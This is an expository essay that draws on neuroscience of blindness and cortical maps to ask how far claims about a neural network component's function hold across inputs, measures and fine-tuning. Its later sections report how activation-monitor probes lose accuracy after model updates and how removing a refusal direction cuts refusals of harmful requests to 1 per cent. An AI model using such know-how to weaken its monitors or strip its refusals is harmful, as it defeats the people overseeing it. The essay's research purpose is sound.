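Studies of blindness suggest experiments on networks that might not otherwise occur to people, such as removing an input. Researchers could start with a model that handles pictures and text, continue training it on text alone, and check whether the components that used to process pictures become important for text. As a control, they could train a second copy on the same text with pictures still included. They could then bring the pictures back for the first copy and see whether the change persists or disappears, as it did when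 Merabet and colleagues removed their volunteers' blindfolds.

The blind controls in the 2023 maze study helped to separate the effects of practice from those of blindness, and a similar control is useful for networks too. For example, a network fine-tuned on medical questions can be compared with a copy fine-tuned for just as long on something unrelated. Any change that appears in both copies probably results from further training in general.

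The problem with task difficulty that Xiao and colleagues describe also arises in networks. Researchers who look for mathematics heads by comparing hard sums with easy reading questions may find heads that respond to any hard question. They should also include hard reading questions and easy sums.

Makin and Krakauer's warning about winner-takes-all maps applies almost unchanged to trained networks. Textbooks show V1 divided into crisp stripes, each belonging to one eye. In a very detailed human scan that Makin and Krakauer reproduce, most voxels responded almost equally to both eyes, and the stripes appeared only after the researchers applied a lenient threshold (p < 0.15) and coloured every remaining voxel either red or blue. Labelling the parts of a network by their strongest response can likewise hide how weak a preference is. A neuron that responds at 0.51 to text and 0.49 to pictures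 gets the same label as one that responds at 0.99 and 0.01, though a tiny change in training could flip the first neuron's label.

Recruitment may also not take the same course every time. Xiao and colleagues report that the links between V1 and other areas vary more among people blind from birth than among sighted people, and that each blind person's pattern stays much the same over about two years. The variation could come from differences in experience or differences present from birth, and it is hard to tell which by studying people. With a network, researchers can fine-tune ten copies of the same model on the same data in ten different orders. If the same heads are recruited in every copy, the original model largely determined which ones would be. If different heads are recruited, a label that is right for a head in one copy may be wrong for the same head in another.

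## What a claim about a component's function can cover

Researchers who study neural networks often describe a component in a few words, such as "this head copies repeated text" or "this neuron detects dogs." Each label is based on results from a particular set of inputs, version of the model, task and measure. For the dog neuron, a researcher might have run one image classifier on a thousand photographs and counted how often the neuron was active.

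Changing only the inputs can make the label wrong. Suppose a set of photographs shows 100 dogs and 900 pieces of furniture, and the neuron is active for 95 of the dogs and 9 pieces of furniture. Dogs then make up 91 per cent of the photographs that activate it. In a second set, of 100 dogs and 900 other animals, the same neuron is active for 95 dogs and 300 wolves, foxes and cats, so dogs make up only 24 per cent of the photographs that activate it.

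A component's function can also depend on the version of the model, the task and the method of measurement. The small transformer that Jain and colleagues built to count a's stopped attending only to a's after some kinds of fine-tuning, so a label for the old version would have been wrong for the new one. One of Gemma's heads responded to whichever fact the task made relevant. The "novelty heads" in Llama seemed important when researchers measured where they attended, but much less so when researchers removed them.

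### Input, operation and use

A label can describe the input a component responds to, the operation it performs, or how later components use its output. In the gain model of V1, these correspond to the signals v and a, the function f, and the later use of y. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) sets a demanding standard, under which researchers understand part of a system when they can describe its inputs, transformation and outputs well enough to replace it with a synthetic part.

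A component's name can describe its input, its operation or its use. "Visual cortex" describes only where the area's signals normally come from, so a response to echoes is less surprising than it would be if "visual" described what the area does. In a neural network, "mover head" describes an operation, copying a word into the answer. "Maths head" describes a use, because researchers find such heads by removing them and seeing which answers go wrong.

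The three accounts of recruitment affect these labels differently:

| Account | Input label ("responds to light") | Operation label ("compares neighbouring places") |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified existing input | Was always incomplete, and is now more misleading | Still true |
| Same computation, new input | Was complete, and is now false or incomplete | Still true |
| New computation | Still true if the input is the same | False |

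None of the accounts determines whether a label for a component's use still applies. In the rewired ferrets, auditory cortex may have kept its operation, as Makin and Krakauer argue, yet the animals treated its output as light. Conversely, a component could start to perform a new operation whose result no later component uses.

### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call them polysemantic, and a leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Two neurons, for example, can represent three features:

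| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Dates | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| French | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 responds equally to dogs and dates, so a researcher who tests it only on animal stories will call it a dog neuron. Later layers can separate the features by using both neurons. When only dogs are present, multiplying each neuron's activity by its entry in the dog row and adding the products gives 1. The same calculation with either of the other two rows gives −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. When dogs and dates occur together, the result for each is only 0.5, so the scheme works best when few features are active at once.

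Researchers therefore often study directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions by applying the idea behind sparse coding to a model's activations, but directions can also be misleading.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed BERT about 625,000 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten from each collection that activated a given neuron most. Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora, to historical events when they came from one set of Wikipedia sentences, and to characters handling objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie, when they came from novels.

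The researchers then had two people look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Both found a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons and for 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. The average neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Both also found patterns for 82 per cent of randomly chosen directions, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that a direction represents anything in the model.

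This seems to happen because BERT places similar sentences near each other and each collection in its own region, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction are likely to be close together and have something in common. A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric did so for 56 of the 768. But the illusion remained when the researchers left out the most unusual sentences.

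Some meanings did hold across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested pairs of neurons and words, and in 1.9 per cent of pairs, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common in all four collections as the neuron's activity rose. Given the rates within each collection, only about 0.5 per cent would do so if the collections were unrelated. The words that did so most often were very common ones, such as "can" and "is", which are much less satisfying labels than "the meaning of songs".

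### Winner-takes-all labels

The mistake with neuron 221 resembles the one that *Against cortical reorganisation* finds in winner-takes-all brain maps. A top-ten list labels a neuron by the sentences that activate it most. Replacing Quora with novels removes those sentences and so changes the label, just as numbing the index finger changed the label of a patch of cortex.

If the collections had been pooled, the neuron's top ten sentences would often have left out the second meaning completely. In 62 per cent of comparisons between two collections, the top ten sentences from one all activated the neuron more strongly than any of the top ten from the other. A better check is to look also at inputs that activate the neuron moderately or weakly.

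Makin and Krakauer apply their criticism to a 1963 experiment in which Wiesel and Hubel kept one eye of newborn kittens shut for several months. Afterwards, the vast majority of the V1 neurons they recorded responded only to the other eye. Many V1 neurons normally respond to both eyes, so the open eye's signals were already arriving there. Textbooks nonetheless describe the result as the open eye taking over cortex that belonged to the closed one.

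This is a good argument against a new input, but labelling alone doesn't explain the kittens' case. Their neurons had stopped responding to the closed eye, and the kittens saw very poorly with it. With the numbed finger, by contrast, the patch's response to the middle finger never changed.

### Finding where a function happens

Use labels also have problems, because they usually come from interventions, and different interventions measure different things. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the reasonable assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.

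Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a model. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The next step is to copy the output of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run into the noisy one. If the probability recovers to 0.5, those layers have restored (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 54 per cent, of what the noise removed.

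They also used an editing method called ROME, which rewrites the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Across 652 facts that the language model GPT-J answered correctly, editing layer 6 worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

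The comparison gave tracing little variation to predict, because edits scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer the researchers tried except the last. The last layer's poor results probably account for much of the 94.7 per cent. But if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there. Tracing did predict success somewhat when Hase and colleagues designed an editing task that closely matched tracing, though the choice of layer still mattered far more.

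There is a similar dispute about patching a single direction. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that patching can change a model's answer through a route the model does not normally use. The direction then looks responsible when it is not, which they called an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition. They attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

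Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand completely, a simulation of the 3,510-transistor chip in an early Atari games console. They disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to only one or two games, and some of these seemed to be "Donkey Kong transistors".

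Each transistor on the chip is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and none is specifically for Donkey Kong. Removing a transistor makes a game fail if the game needs that circuit while starting up. Calling a transistor "necessary for Donkey Kong" correctly labels its use within this set of games, but it doesn't describe the transistor's operation and probably wouldn't help predict whether a fourth game would fail without it. The same caution applies to the five heads that Bair and colleagues found to be necessary for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B.

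Recording activity was misleading in a different way. Some transistors switched on and off at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting brightness. A chip is very different from a brain or a trained network, and these tests covered only the start of each game. Still, a method that mislabels parts of a system this simple needs another check when it is used on a brain.

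### Probes after further training

Some companies now rely on labels for parts of a network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes Google uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It can cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read every request. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so the label "detects cyber misuse" was too broad even before anyone changed the model.

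Models do change after release, and Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how this affects the probes. Duan trained probes on two language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and kept the probes fixed while updating the models. Duan measured the probes' performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

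Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43 per cent of cases, and LoRA on a quantised model in 54 per cent. In about one case in seven after fine-tuning, the AUC was below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable.

These percentages are less precise than one would expect from 2,520 cases, because the 1,680 cases that involved fine-tuning came from only eight fine-tunings, four for each model. Duan tested each of these with many probes and layers. Another eight fine-tunings could give noticeably different percentages, but the contrast with quantisation is large enough that it would probably remain.

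The result also depended on what the probe detected. The table covers all the updates, including quantisation.

| Probe detects | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in detections at 1% false alarms | AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
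| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

The probe for high-stakes situations hardly changed by AUC, but with false alarms limited to 1 per cent of ordinary requests, it typically missed another 12 of every 100 high-stakes ones. The probe for personal information did worst by AUC, perhaps partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove such information.

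In most cases the updated activations still contained the information. New probes trained on them typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the original probes without new labels. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The criterion was lenient, since it required recovering only half the loss, but the repaired probes for harmful requests and personal information did about as well as before the updates.

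So the claim that a particular direction indicates personal information often became unreliable after fine-tuning, even though the layer still carried information about whether a prompt contains personal information. It makes sense to retest claims about particular directions after every fine-tuning, as Duan recommends.

### Dictionaries after further training

How much fine-tuning appears to change a model's activations depends heavily on the measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. After training on a logic task, the activations in layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but only 0.557 when both sets were expressed in a dictionary of features made for the original model. In layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

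The cosine similarity for layer 22 could understate the change. Suppose every activation vector has a constant part of length 10 and an informative part of length 2, at right angles to it. If fine-tuning replaced the informative part with one in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity would still be 100/104, or 0.96. The dictionary figure may instead exaggerate the change, because each entry has a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a fall from 1.01 to 0.99 switches the entry off. Chopra could have shown how much of the drop was due to thresholds by adding small random changes to the original activations and measuring the similarity again.

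Other studies test whether an existing dictionary can still reconstruct activations after the model has changed. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that dictionaries made for a base model worked well in its instruction-tuned version at five depths and clearly worse only at the deepest layer tested. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports a similar result for removing weights. An existing dictionary for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1 per cent of the variation in activations unexplained. After researchers removed half the weights, this rose to 2.4 per cent with one method of choosing which to remove and 7.7 per cent with another.

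A dictionary can reconstruct activity well even if its entries have not kept their meanings. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed models that trained repeatedly on model-generated text. In one of them, updating the dictionary largely restored its reconstruction, but information that a few entries had once captured remained more spread out. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries for fine-tuned models reconstructed activity much better than those for base models but were far worse at detecting AI-written text.

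### Steering directions after further training

Researchers add a steering direction to a model's activations, or remove it from them, to change the model's behaviour. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether such directions still work after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Directions for truthfulness still worked, and one from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B changed the Instruct version's true-or-false answers about as well as the Instruct version's own.

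Refusal was different. The researchers took a refusal direction from each of three versions of the model and applied each one to the Instruct version. One of the three versions was a separate fine-tuning of the same base model.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct version | 1% | 100% |
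| Separately fine-tuned version | 36% | 98% |
| Base version | 95% | 8% |

The base direction had almost no effect on the Instruct version, but it was also fairly weak in the base model, where adding it raised refusals of harmless requests only from 1 to 59 per cent. The base model refused few harmful requests, so there was less refusal behaviour from which to extract a direction. The base direction may therefore have failed in the Instruct version more because training created the behaviour than because training moved it.

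A refusal direction is more likely to survive fine-tuning if the model already refuses reliably. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), researchers took the refusal direction from Llama-2-7b-chat and wrote it into a version of the model fine-tuned on medical data, in the weights of the layer where they found refusal after fine-tuning. This reduced the success of one automated attack by 87 per cent. The direction was still useful in this case, although fine-tuning can shift the layer where researchers find it.

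These results seem to conflict with Duan's, in which the probe for unsafe requests was the most stable of the four. But Duan also started with models that already refused, and the probe's task was easier. It only had to recognise a kind of input, whereas a steering direction must produce the right effect on later layers.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was different from the best one for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Probes also transferred between models better than steering did in 11 of 12 pairs. If a company's probe still works after an update, that is therefore little evidence that a steering direction at the same layer still works. Steering directions can also resemble each other without being effective. *On the Generalization of Steering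 Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that directions for the same purpose from different datasets were moderately similar in Qwen-3.5 9B, but steering had no effect on the model's behaviour.

### The case that many labels hold

A label for a component's function often remains accurate after the network changes. Du and colleagues used causal tracing to map where Llama-3.1-8B processed simple facts, and the maps for the base and Instruct versions had a correlation of at least 0.98 on seven datasets. They had set all values in the lower half of the range to zero, so the correlation mainly reflects the locations with the strongest effects. In another test, truthfulness probes from the base version scored within four percentage points of the Instruct version's own probes on all six datasets. Prakash and colleagues have stronger evidence about the heads that track objects in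 boxes, because they tested what the heads did after fine-tuning.

Some labels carry over between models that companies trained separately. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) described each new example by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors. If one model's activations were a rotated copy of another's, every angle would be the same in both. A probe that uses the angles can therefore work in a model whose neurons are arranged differently.

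On average, these probes kept 85 to 99 per cent of their performance above chance when moved to another model, depending on the kind of task. On one set of exam questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.948 when applied to a Llama model with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. The angle-based probes also held up better than ordinary ones after fine-tuning.

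This is good evidence that different models organise some information in similar ways, but the transfer clearly failed in some cases. The transferred probe had an AUC of 0.524, close to guessing, for predicting whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would solve a mathematics problem. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the information was present in a form the transferred probe could not use. Bakker and Louizos also found that performance dropped more when they allowed few false alarms, as a company monitoring millions of requests would have to.

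The effects of steering can be just as uneven. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took directions that change the language a model replies in and transferred them from a small Gemma model to a larger one. The transferred directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few results in between, so an average over all the languages would have described hardly any of them.

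### What a well-scoped claim would say

A well-scoped claim specifies the component, the model version, the inputs, the task, the measure and the comparison, and whether it concerns input, operation or use. For example, "These five heads do mathematics" would become "Removing these five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowers its accuracy on school mathematics problems by 40.6 percentage points and on general tests by 1.0", which is a claim about use. To add that the heads perform arithmetic, researchers would have to show what the heads compute from different numbers.

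Claims about the brain can be rewritten in the same way. "Visual cortex processes echoes in blind people" would become "In six expert echolocators, V1 was more active during clicks with echoes than during the same clicks without them." The rewritten claim concerns only the input, so it would still be true if V1 did nothing useful with the echoes.

Researchers can also make a claim too narrow. A claim about 512 particular prompts is unlikely to be wrong, but it doesn't predict how the model will respond to other prompts. A more useful claim goes beyond the original test and makes a prediction that others can check. For example, researchers might claim that a probe will still catch 90 per cent of harmful requests, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, after the model is fine-tuned on medical text.
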